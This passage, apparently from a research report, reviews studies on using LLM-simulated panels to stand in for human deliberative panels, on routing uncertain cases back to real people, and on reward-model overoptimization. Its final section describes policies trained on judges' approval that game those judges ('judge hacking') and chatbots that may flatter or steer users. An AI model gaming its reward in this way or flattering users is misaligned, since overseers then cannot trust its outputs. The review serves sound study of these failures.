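Then the team ran the same agents in a sealed monologue, in which each agent spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. If the discussion had been changing minds, the rooms should have ended somewhere else. This is where they ended with GPT-6-sol, the main model:

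| Position | Agents in favor after discussion (of 6) | After monologue (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment before growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Use penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapt to climate change before switching energy sources | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Back renewables before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Expand childcare before improving school curricula | 5.55 | 5.80 |
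| Give families tax benefits before cash | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ease home-loan limits before reserving housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

Every room had started at three. The average difference between discussion and monologue was less than half an agent per room in five of the six models, and may have been slightly more than half in the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash. Other agents did have some effect. With GPT-6-sol, the difference between discussion and monologue was about a third of an agent per room larger than the difference between two runs of the same monologue. Most of that extra difference came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas were divided at the start.

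When the agents retook the survey without speaking, some answers changed but the rooms stayed near an even split. So the agents seem to have moved mainly because of the text they produced. On six of the seven questions, rooms finished with similar splits whether they started unanimous for one side, evenly split or unanimous for the other. On five of the seven, the real population's split fell outside the range of those final splits.

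Agents changed sides much less often when the prompt named their starting position. Jang and colleagues gave each agent a position, either its own survey answer or one assigned to it. When the debate prompt didn't mention this position, about half the agents changed sides. When one line in the first-round prompt named it, 1% or fewer changed sides with GPT-6-sol, and between 1% and 27% did with the other models. In a further test with GPT-6-sol, agents opened by arguing for their assigned side, and none left it. Hiding an ally's turns from the final survey made no difference, but hiding the agent's own turns led 47% to change sides.

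A developer who includes or omits that line is therefore deciding, perhaps without noticing, how stubborn the simulated members are. Reading the transcripts won't reveal the problem, because rooms in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as the others for justification, respect and responsiveness.

### The Shin-Kori test

These experiments show that simulated discussion has little effect on the agents, but they don't compare it with real discussion. Jang and colleagues made that comparison using a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to Participedia, an online catalog of public participation, 478 people attended the orientation. They received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter by each side, and 471 voted at the end of a three-day session. The panel recommended finishing the reactors by 59.5%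 to 40.5% (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). The head of the commission said that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views.

The agents were the team's 498 simulated respondents from that poll, matched to the panel on sex, age and initial opinion. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in 83 groups of six. The figures below are the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side:

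| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
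| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, so a developer who took a label from any of them would have got the wrong one. Much of the error arose before the discussion. Reading the summaries moved five of the six models away from resuming construction, by as much as 28 points, while the real panel moved slightly toward it. A forecast that nobody would change their mind would have put the final share for resuming at 57.0%, which is off by 2.2 points, compared with 10 to 29 points for the simulated discussions.

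The real panel's line looks flat partly because it leaves out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from 28% to 39%. So many people made up their minds, and on balance they split in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided. When the team gave the agents an undecided option, 11% to 67% chose it at the start and 0% to 27% chose it after the debate, depending on the model. The agents' final splits between resuming, halting and undecided were still far from the real panel's.

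All six models named the right outcome when asked directly, so ignorance of the case probably doesn't explain why their simulations went the other way. Knowing the case too well doesn't seem to explain it either, since changing the reactors' name to a fictional one brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel.

Telling agents the real respondent's first answer helped more. Final support for resuming was then between 43% and 54%, closer to the panel's for every model. But this was mostly because agents adopted the answer given in the prompt, so the method largely carried the respondent's first answer forward. Among agents whose own answer after reading the summaries conflicted with the one in the prompt, 88% to 100% ended on the prompt's side.

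The team also tested how much the source of an argument matters. Each agent read a statement opposing its current position, with one of three labels or no label. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the statement was labeled as their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labeled as an expert's and 18% when it was labeled as another participant's. In all six models, agents switched less often when the statement was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label.

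The test had no human comparison, and real people may also trust a stranger less than an expert. The result for the agents' own turns is harder to explain this way, because a person who saw a statement they disagreed with under their own name would be more likely to object to it than adopt it. The agents may have treated the label as an instruction about which side to take, but the study doesn't show why they responded as they did.

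Each agent had only five facts about its person, and none about their attitudes to energy or risk. The summaries were about 340 Korean characters each. Each agent had three short turns in the debate, which had no moderators, expert presentations or questions. The models ran with their reasoning switched off. Twins with rich records and a fuller discussion might do better. Because the committee released individual records only from the first survey, the study compares totals and can't show whether the agents who switched represented the people who did.

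A second real poll suggests that the problem isn't limited to nuclear power or Korea. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) built personas of the 526 voters in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll, using 13 facts about each voter. After deliberating, the real voters agreed 0.21 points less, on a scale from 0 to 10, with a set of mostly hostile statements about the other party. After a balanced briefing, GPT-5.1's personas agreed 0.50 points more. The personas from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 agreed less, as the real voters did, but their shifts were five to seven times as large. DeepSeek V3's personas barely changed.

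Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as gardening, chess and the history of pasta. The personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini then became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the effect of the real event. Wali and Tayyab take this as evidence that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. It also means that putting almost any text before the question can change a persona's answer more than deliberation changes a real voter's. The treatments differed, though, because the real voters had discussions and sessions with experts as well as the briefing. Adding simulated discussion brought GPT-5.1's personas closer to the voters but increased Gemini's overshoot from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

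### Training on real discussions

None of these models had learned from people deliberating. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) collected data for training models to do so. The team put 2,788 Americans in groups of four to discuss one of 107 contested topics. Each person chatted for four minutes with each of the others and gave a private opinion, on a six-point scale, before and after. The team then built a twin of each person, gave it that person's demographics, opening opinion and reasons for it, and had the twins hold the discussion.

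Untrained twins agreed with one another too readily. Within the human groups, the standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10 on average, but among twins built on the open model Llama-3.1-8B it fell by 0.34. Fine-tuning the model on other groups' conversations reduced this fall to 0.06. Training also made the simulations more realistic on topics the model hadn't seen, which a panel would need. The twins still made errors in predicting how much each individual's opinion would change, and these errors were larger when the twins responded to messages they had generated themselves instead of real ones.

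Chuang and colleagues also found that untrained twins moved toward their partner's position more strongly than people did. The apparent conflict with the Korean result, that agents hardly needed one another to change position, may be due to agents drifting toward the middle on their own. Such an agent will usually appear to be moving toward its partner, because someone with an extreme opinion nearly always has a partner closer to the middle. Distinguishing this drift from a partner's influence would require a sealed monologue, which the American study didn't include. The studies also differed in their models and conversation lengths, so drift is only a possible explanation.

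The most favorable evidence comes from *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), which uses a less demanding test of simulated members: whether the group's outcome stays the same. Groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement they might all accept, each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the critiques, then substituted the models' critiques for either one person's or everyone's.

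They define the quality of a set of representatives by the gap

max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | real members], E[Q(ω) | representatives] )

Here τ is the procedure that turns contributions into a decision, ω is the decision, Q gives its value to each participant, and L measures the difference between the two sets of expected values. A small difference means that, whatever the procedure, participants can expect a decision worth about as much to them as if the represented person had taken part, though the representative may use quite different words. This suits a panel well, since the developer needs the label the panel would have reached and doesn't need a perfect imitation of its deliberation.

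The data covered 2,290 people, and the team tested the models on new questions with 462 people whose data was not used in training. When models without fine-tuning wrote the critiques, participants would have valued the final statements clearly less. Fine-tuned models caused little or no loss, even when they wrote every critique in the group.

The experiment used one mediator, and it relied on another model to estimate how much each participant would agree with the result rather than asking them. The mediator also tended to ignore critiques that differed from the others, so a representative could pass the test without voicing a lone dissenter's objection. On a wealth tax, one participant had warned that rich people would leave the country if the tax was too severe. The smaller fine-tuned model wrote only that it agreed with the draft, while the larger one raised that worry.

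The representatives had an easier task than the Korean agents. They started from the person's own writing on the same question, and participants never saw one another's contributions. The study is evidence that a model can predict how someone would comment on a draft, but not that it can predict how they would respond to a neighbor's argument. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for testing procedures, and want real people to evaluate the results.

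### Finding arguments for real members

A developer can also use simulated discussions more modestly, to collect arguments for real members to weigh. Jang and colleagues suggest this use because their agents gave varied reasons, and most agents gave some for both sides. The surveys recorded opinions but not arguments, so we don't know whether real people would raise the same reasons. Asking a model directly for the case on each side might work as well as simulating a discussion, since the sealed monologues scored at least as high for the quality of their justifications.

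We know more about what happens when real people discuss an issue with a model. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss proposals from past deliberative polls with one of six chatbots, for about ten minutes on average. The 65 proposals included the 34 from Meta's forum, such as making chatbots inoffensive by default. Average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the original polls, but not in a control group that chatted about travel.

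The chats left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans essentially unchanged, though, whereas in the original polls it shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but they haven't tested this. For a panel, losing this convergence could matter as much as the shift in averages, because part of the value of a considered verdict comes from hearing people who disagree.

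The same results show the danger that a chatbot will steer the panel. The six chatbots moved people in much the same way, so switching to another company's model wouldn't necessarily remove a bias. If a chatbot briefs a panel that is judging a chatbot's behavior, it partly influences the panel's judgment of that behavior. Hewitt and colleagues are especially concerned about shifts that benefit the model's maker.

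One safeguard is to let members hear real people. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to select from recorded interviews with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and hiring. A user drafts a policy, sees each interviewee's predicted support for it, and can play a clip of that person explaining their views. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the clips reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted support, and their drafts acknowledged more points of view. The comparison group was given no reasons for the interviewees' views, so the trial doesn't show that voices work better than written arguments.

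The predictions matched the interviewees' own stated positions 82% of the time. Since the model picks clips that fit its prediction, a wrong prediction could make someone seem to argue for a policy they oppose. A panel can avoid this by asking members to record their reasons along with their first verdicts and to approve any excerpt before others hear it. A language model could then supply arguments that members didn't record, after people on each side have checked that their case is stated fairly.

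To detect steering, the developer can give the added arguments to a random half of the panel and compare the two halves' judgments. With 50 members in each half, the margin of error on a single case is about 20 percentage points, so the developer should look for a consistent shift in the same direction across many cases.

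## Sending uncertain cases back to the real panel

Some simulated verdicts will be wrong even if the simulator did well in tests before use. Real members can still judge a few hundred more cases, so the developer has to decide which cases to send them and which to let the simulator label. This decision is called routing. A predicted acceptance rate near 50% is not enough reason to send a case back, because the panel may in fact be evenly split, and real verdicts would then only confirm the prediction.

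### Three cases with the same prediction

Suppose a simulated panel predicts 50% acceptance for each of these responses:

| Response | What the 100 real members would do | What asking them would change |
|---|---|---|
| A joke about a politician | 50 accept it, 50 reject it, and all would repeat their verdicts next week | Very little |
| A vague answer about a dispute over a fence | Each member could go either way, and about half would change their verdict next week | Very little |
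| A refusal to keep chatting until the user gets some sleep | 90 reject it, but the panel has never judged anything similar | The estimate falls from 50% to 10% |

Panel members disagree with one another about the joke, and each member is unsure about the fence. They have a clear view of the refusal, but the simulator has no data on similar cases, so only the refusal needs to go back to the panel. If the panel has judged many political jokes, the simulator's prediction of an even split may be well supported, and a developer who trains on acceptance rates can use it.

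The developer can't see the middle column of the table, but can fit several simulators to different parts of the panel's records and compare their predictions. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, use a standard formula for this:

model ignorance = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict peaks at 1 when the prediction is 50%. If ten simulators all predict 50%, both terms are 1 and the ignorance is 0. If five predict 95% and five predict 5%, the average is still 50%, so the first term is 1. But the second term, the average entropy of the individual predictions, is 0.29, so the ignorance is 0.71.

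The formula doesn't distinguish the joke from the fence, since the simulators could all predict 50% for both. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask members twice. If a member accepts a response with probability π on any given day, their two verdicts match with probability π² + (1 − π)². This probability is 100% for every member in the joke case and 50% for every member in the fence case.

Inoshita and Ueno tested the formula on Reddit comments that three to five people had labeled with emotions such as anger or joy. The second term, predicted disagreement, had a rank correlation of 0.49 with how often people actually disagreed about each emotion, though with only 23 emotions the true figure could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.78. When they used the ignorance term to choose which comments to label next, the model learned less than when they chose at random. They link this to some emotions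 being much rarer than others in the data. The distinction between disagreement and ignorance is clear in theory, but a developer shouldn't assume that the estimates of either are good.

### When a real verdict is worth its cost

The developer should ask the panel when the expected loss from a simulated label exceeds the cost of real verdicts:

chance that the simulated label is wrong × loss from a wrong label > cost of asking

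Asking 100 members about a case costs $12 at 12 cents a verdict, which is roughly what a Stanford participant's answer cost. If a wrong label does $60 of damage to the training data, the developer should ask the panel whenever the chance of error is above 20%, because the expected damage is then more than $12.

The damage from a wrong majority label is harder to estimate, but it should grow with the number of extra members the label overrules. On a case that splits 51–49, the wrong label overrules only two more members than the right one. On the refusal, labeling the response "accept" overrules 90 members instead of 10. At 75 cents for each extra member overruled, the wrong label costs $1.50 on the close case and $60 on the refusal. If the chance of error is 50% on both, the expected losses are $0.75 and $30, so only the refusal is worth sending to the panel for $12. A flat $60 for every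 wrong label would send every close case to the panel, because even an excellent simulator picks the wrong side of a 51–49 split about half the time. A developer may want real people to decide the most divisive cases for other reasons, but the expected loss doesn't justify it.

The developer often doesn't need to ask the whole panel. Asking twenty members chosen at random costs $2.40, and if 18 of them reject a response, the developer can stop there. When the full panel is split 55–45, the majority of a sample this small will often differ from the panel's, but that error matters little because the panel is almost evenly divided.

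### Signals that a prediction may be wrong

The developer can't observe the chance of error on a new case, so they have to estimate it. The simplest way is to ask the model how confident it is. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found this close to useless when GPT-4-turbo predicted which of two chatbot responses most people preferred. A correct prediction had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one only 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Using the probability that the model assigned to its own answer raised this to 64%.

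The paper's own method reached 72%. It prompts the model five times, each time with a few choices made by a different real annotator, and measures how much the five predictions agree. Imitating different people accounted for little of the gain, because the method still scored 70.5% when the examples had random labels. These models are long out of date, so the ranking of the signals is more informative than the figures.

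Low confidence can also be a prediction that people will disagree. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes a model trained to report confidence near 0.5 when annotators are split. A developer who routed cases by that number would send the joke to the panel but might not send the refusal.

Variation across runs is easy to measure, but the Stanford twins nearly always repeated their answers, including the wrong ones. Disagreement among simulators is more informative if they were built from different models or data. Distance from judged cases is the only one of these signals that doesn't depend on the simulators' predictions, so it can flag a case that they all get wrong with high confidence. To measure it, the developer converts each case to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and checks how close the nearest judged cases are. None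 of these studies tested whether distance works for routing cases to the panel. Imam's model did worse on surveys from outside its training series, which suggests that unfamiliar cases are riskier, but distance will also flag harmless unfamiliar cases, such as an unusual recipe.

With enough past verdicts, a developer can train a separate model to predict the simulator's errors. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, did this at the online retailer Wayfair, where a language model checks whether a photo can be a product's main image. When people reviewed the 21.7% of photos that the predictor rated riskiest, overall accuracy rose from about 69% to 82.8%. Reviewing the same number at random would have raised it to about 76%. Choosing photos by the language model's own confidence gave 82.0% accuracy after people reviewed 20.0% of them, so the trained predictor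 added little accuracy, though it reduced computing costs.

Whatever the signal, the developer needs real verdicts to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues begin with a threshold so strict that the model labels only its most confident cases. Using 500 cases with known human choices, they calculate an upper limit on the error rate, then relax the threshold as long as that limit stays below the target error rate. In a test on summaries with a target of 90% agreement with the majority, a chain of three models met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials and labeled 55.7% of cases. GPT-4, with its confidence treated as the probability of agreement, labeled 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42.0% of trials. The limit on the error rate holds only for cases like the 500, so the developer has to reset the threshold as the policy's responses change.

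### Predicting where people disagree

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, a content-moderation study, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested whether simulators' reasons are a better signal than their votes. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano as five moderators, whose prompts emphasized harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each moderator decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. The researchers then measured how similar the five justifications were and whether at least four of the five decisions matched.

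They used 1,000 comments from a public collection that keeps every human rater's score, after setting the similarity threshold on 200 others. The task was to find the quarter of comments on which people disagreed most:

| Signal | Chance of ranking a high-disagreement comment above another | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One moderator's stated confidence | 61% | 0.47 |
| Agreement across ten runs of one moderator | 64% | 0.49 |
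| Split of the five votes | 66% | 0.50 |
| Variety of meaning across ten runs | 67% | 0.51 |
| Dissimilarity of the justifications | 68% | 0.51 |
| Justifications and votes combined | 72% | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 labeled comments | 73% | 0.56 |

F1 is high only when a method finds most of the high-disagreement comments and flags few others. Flagging everything would score about 0.40, so even the best result is modest. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3 gave similar results. The combined method's score fell to 0.50 when it used five identical prompts instead of five perspectives, so its advantage depended on the different perspectives.

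The combined method sorts comments into four types:

| Justifications | Decisions | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about comments on which the moderators gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. One such comment accused an unnamed group of losing touch with reality and destroying everything "we" had built. The moderators all noticed the hostility and the political context, but those focused on harm and community norms removed it, while those focused on free expression and the law kept it. The split could reflect a conflict of values, or it could have arisen because nobody knew who the group was. Wawer and Chudziak don't claim that their method can distinguish these explanations.

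The main limitation for a panel is that the study predicts where people disagree rather than where a simulator lacks knowledge. A perfect score would therefore mean sending back every contentious comment, such as a joke about a politician, even if the simulator could already predict the panel's answers. The method could help a developer find cases that need a label such as "present both sides". As a routing rule it would be expensive, because the moderators' decisions split on 762 of the 1,000 comments. It could also miss cases that matter. Wawer and Chudziak treat the 41 comments with similar reasons and matching decisions as candidates for automatic handling, but people disagreed about these more than about the comments on which the moderators agreed for different reasons.

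### Simulators that agree and are wrong

Agreement among simulators is weak evidence that they are right when they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer among 100 people. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, that shared answer would almost never be wrong, but it differed from the human majority's on 29 of the 319.

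A standard formula converts shared error into an effective number of judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Kohli's nine had a correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.2. A simulated panel of 100 with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 4.8, and no number of extra panelists could bring it above 5.

Using models from several companies doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on more than 90% of comparisons between responses, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five smaller open models to a group of six leading ones raised the group's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, because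 the two kinds of model made different mistakes.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, show why collecting more agreement among reviewers may never help. Suppose reviewers support a correct label 73% of the time and an incorrect one 27%. If they share a bias toward a particular incorrect label, such as a preference for longer responses, they might support that label 73% of the time too. A method that treats the reviewers as independent will then assign that label a higher and higher probability of being correct as it collects more reviews.

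JABER is a quality-control method that jointly estimates the chance that a label is correct and the chance of a shared bias. Suppose these start at 70% and 30%. Repeated support rules out the combinations that would produce a different level of support, leaving only a correct label without bias (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and an incorrect label with bias (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). JABER's confidence in the label therefore levels off at 0.49 / 0.58, or 84%, however many reviewers it adds. It then applies a version of the deferral rule, comparing the expected loss from accepting the label with the cost and likely benefit of another review, a new label or an independent arbiter.

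In one test, the claim to check was that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The book was published that day, so the original label, "refuted", was correct. The researchers had given the reviewing models a background note with the wrong date, and the models changed the label to "supported". JABER estimated a 76% chance that the new label was correct, but still sent the claim to an arbiter that looked up the evidence without seeing the note. The arbiter restored the original label.

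JABER made no errors on 40 such claims, while a version that ignored shared bias made one. The test was small, the researchers had planted the bias, and a fixed sequence of the same checks did equally well. Their analysis of LLMBar, a benchmark of choices between responses, is more worrying for simulated panels. On its adversarial cases, further judgments supported correct initial choices 68.8% of the time and incorrect ones 68.5%, so agreement gave almost no information about whether the initial choice was correct.

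On a panel, the real members are the independent source. JABER can allow only for biases that somebody has listed, and a developer won't think of them all, so the developer also has to send the panel a random sample of the confident cases. If 9% of the confident labels are wrong, as in Kohli's unanimous cases, a sample of 300 will contain about 27 errors. If it contains none, the developer can be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%.

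### Correcting the average

A random audit drawn from all the cases can also correct the simulators' overall acceptance rate. Suppose the simulators accept 70% of 100,000 cases. The developer draws 1,000 cases at random and has the panel judge them. On those 1,000, the simulators accept 71% and the panel accepts 62%, so the simulators are 9 points too generous. The corrected rate is

70% + (62% − 71%) = 61%

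This method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces it to an older technique in survey research. The correction works even if the simulators are badly biased, because the audit measures the bias. But the audit has to be random. If the developer used the cases that routing had sent back, the correction would reflect only the simulators' errors on the hardest cases. The developer can still oversample uncertain cases if the verdicts are weighted to compensate. For example, if the audit takes one in 20 uncertain cases and one in 200 confident ones, each confident case should count ten times as much as an uncertain one.

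The correction fixes the average and leaves every individual label as it was. Suppose the 1,000 audited cases look like this:

| | Panel accepts | Panel rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators accept | 570 | 140 |
| Simulators reject | 50 | 240 |

The simulators are wrong on 190 cases, which implies about 19,000 wrong labels among the 100,000. The developer can't identify those labels from the true rate of about 61%. If the developer changed 9,000 acceptances to rejections at random to match the corrected rate, about 7,200 of the changed labels would have been right before, and the number of wrong labels would rise to about 24,000. The corrected rate is useful for reporting how often the panel would approve of a policy's responses, or for comparing two policies, but a training set needs correct labels on particular cases.

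The simulators do make the estimated rate more precise. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

(variance of simulated labels) / 100,000 + (variance of real minus simulated labels) / 1,000

In this example the margin of error is ±2.7 points, compared with ±3.0 for the audit alone. Without simulators, reaching ±2.7 would require auditing about 1,280 cases. If the simulated labels were unrelated to the real ones, subtracting them would only add noise. Developers can guard against this by multiplying the simulated labels by a number between 0 and 1 wherever they appear in the correction. At 0, the result is the audit's own average.

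Gains on real surveys have been small. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions about opinions and health, using census data to make predictions for people outside the surveys. Conventional statistical predictions improved the estimates as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would have, and language models' predictions helped less. Making up for a 10% shortage of participants would take a correlation of about 0.32 between people and their twins, but the highest that Wang and colleagues found in their 12 experiments was 0.26.

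A panel's audit might gain more, because it averages over cases, and simulators predict differences between questions better than differences between people. It also helps to collect the most real verdicts on the cases where the simulators' error varies most. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to allocate verdicts this way before any real answers exist.

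### Updating the simulator

The deferral rule undervalues real verdicts, especially early on, because each one replaces a simulated verdict and can also improve later predictions. Lyu and colleagues recommend sending many cases to people at first, then using their labels to retrain the system and relax the thresholds.

To update a reward model, the developer adds the new verdicts to the old ones and refits each member's weights. Under the pooling formula used for Ruth, going from 20 verdicts to 30 raises the weight on a member's own record from 50% to 60%. To update a digital twin, the developer adds the new verdicts to its prompt, but this may not make it more accurate. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites an analysis of Twin-2K-500 in which twins had an accuracy of 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. Recent verdicts on similar cases will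 probably help more, but the developer should check this on cases left out of the update.

Lyu and colleagues also point out that the cases sent to people aren't a random sample, since most are ambiguous or were misjudged by the models. A simulator retrained only on these could get worse at ordinary cases. The training data should therefore include some randomly chosen cases. Random selection also did better than the ignorance signal in Inoshita and Ueno's experiment. Once the developer has scored the old simulator on the randomly audited cases, they can add those cases to the training data. They can't then test the new simulator on them, so each update needs a fresh random audit.

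## Training a policy against a simulated panel's approval

A random audit estimates how often the simulators are wrong about the policy's current responses. Training then shifts the policy toward responses the simulators score highly, including ones they overrate. A simulator that does well on ordinary responses can therefore still lead to overoptimization.

### How a policy finds a simulator's mistakes

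Suppose the simulated score of a response is its real quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The policy writes 1,000 candidate responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. On average, that score is about 4.6 points above the mean, but the response's real quality is only about 2.3 points above the mean, because picking the highest score favors large positive errors as much as real quality.

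That problem is mild because real quality still rises with more searching. It gets worse when the policy produces responses outside the range that members judged. For example, if longer answers in the panel's record were usually better, a simulator may learn that longer is better, and the policy can keep adding length well past the point where anybody wants it.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows that training a policy on a judge's approval can raise approval while lowering accuracy. The study used school math problems because their answers can be checked. The policy, a small language model, wrote solutions, and its reward came from a second language model that judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. With one mid-sized judge, 150 training steps raised the share of solutions to new problems that the judge accepted from 57% to 91%, while the share that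 were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With the smallest judge used with this policy, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy ended at 32%, so the falls came from training on the judges' approval.

The strongest judge did better. Its acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58%, while accuracy ended where it started. But it still accepted fluent, wrong solutions, including one whose only error was in the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A developer with a simulated panel has no answer key, so they would see only the rising acceptance rate.

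### Distance from the starting model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard mathematical description of this pattern. Collecting enough human judgments to trace it would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of the public. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the large one. They then optimized responses against the small models and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

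They measured the amount of optimization using the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting model. This is the average of ln(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting model) over the trained policy's responses. If training makes a typical response about 7.4 times as likely, the divergence is about 2.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Freedman's pipeline does something similar when it has personal reward models vote on a few candidates. Best-of-n has a divergence of ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold reward follows

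R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α describes how fast real quality rises at first, and β how fast errors eat into the gain. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the formula gives:

| Candidates per prompt | Divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

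The gold reward peaks at about 43 candidates. Beyond that, it falls while the small model's score keeps rising, and by 60,000 candidates most of the benefit is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself, the curve is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72 and falls to zero when d is 7.39. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

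Larger reward models and more data both improved the results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A panel's 5,000 verdicts would exceed that threshold, but it was measured with GPT-3-era models and noiseless labels, so the threshold for a real panel could be quite different.

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on recorded comparisons, but they overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for real quality. Correcting for response length didn't eliminate the problem.

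### More simulated labels don't permit more training

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one, starting from a simplified model in which the qualities of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

M comparisons can mention at most 2M different responses. If only a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt, the data help with about 2pM of them. The data contain no information about the others, whose expected quality is therefore just the average. So the best a policy can do is pick the best of about 2pM responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above average. A separate argument shows that a policy at divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K).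 Together these give

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

If 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the limits are:

| Comparisons (M) | Divergence beyond which the limit stops rising | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.6 | 3.0σ |
| 50,000 | 6.9 | 3.7σ |
| 500,000 | 9.2 | 4.3σ |

A hundred times as much data raises the limit by about 40% and doubles the divergence up to which training helps. Training past that divergence adds no benefit in this model and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

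The team tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the public, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, or about 95% to 96% with noisy labels. Plain ln M fitted nearly as well in some settings, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for steeply diminishing returns. No people labeled the comparisons, and the team selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

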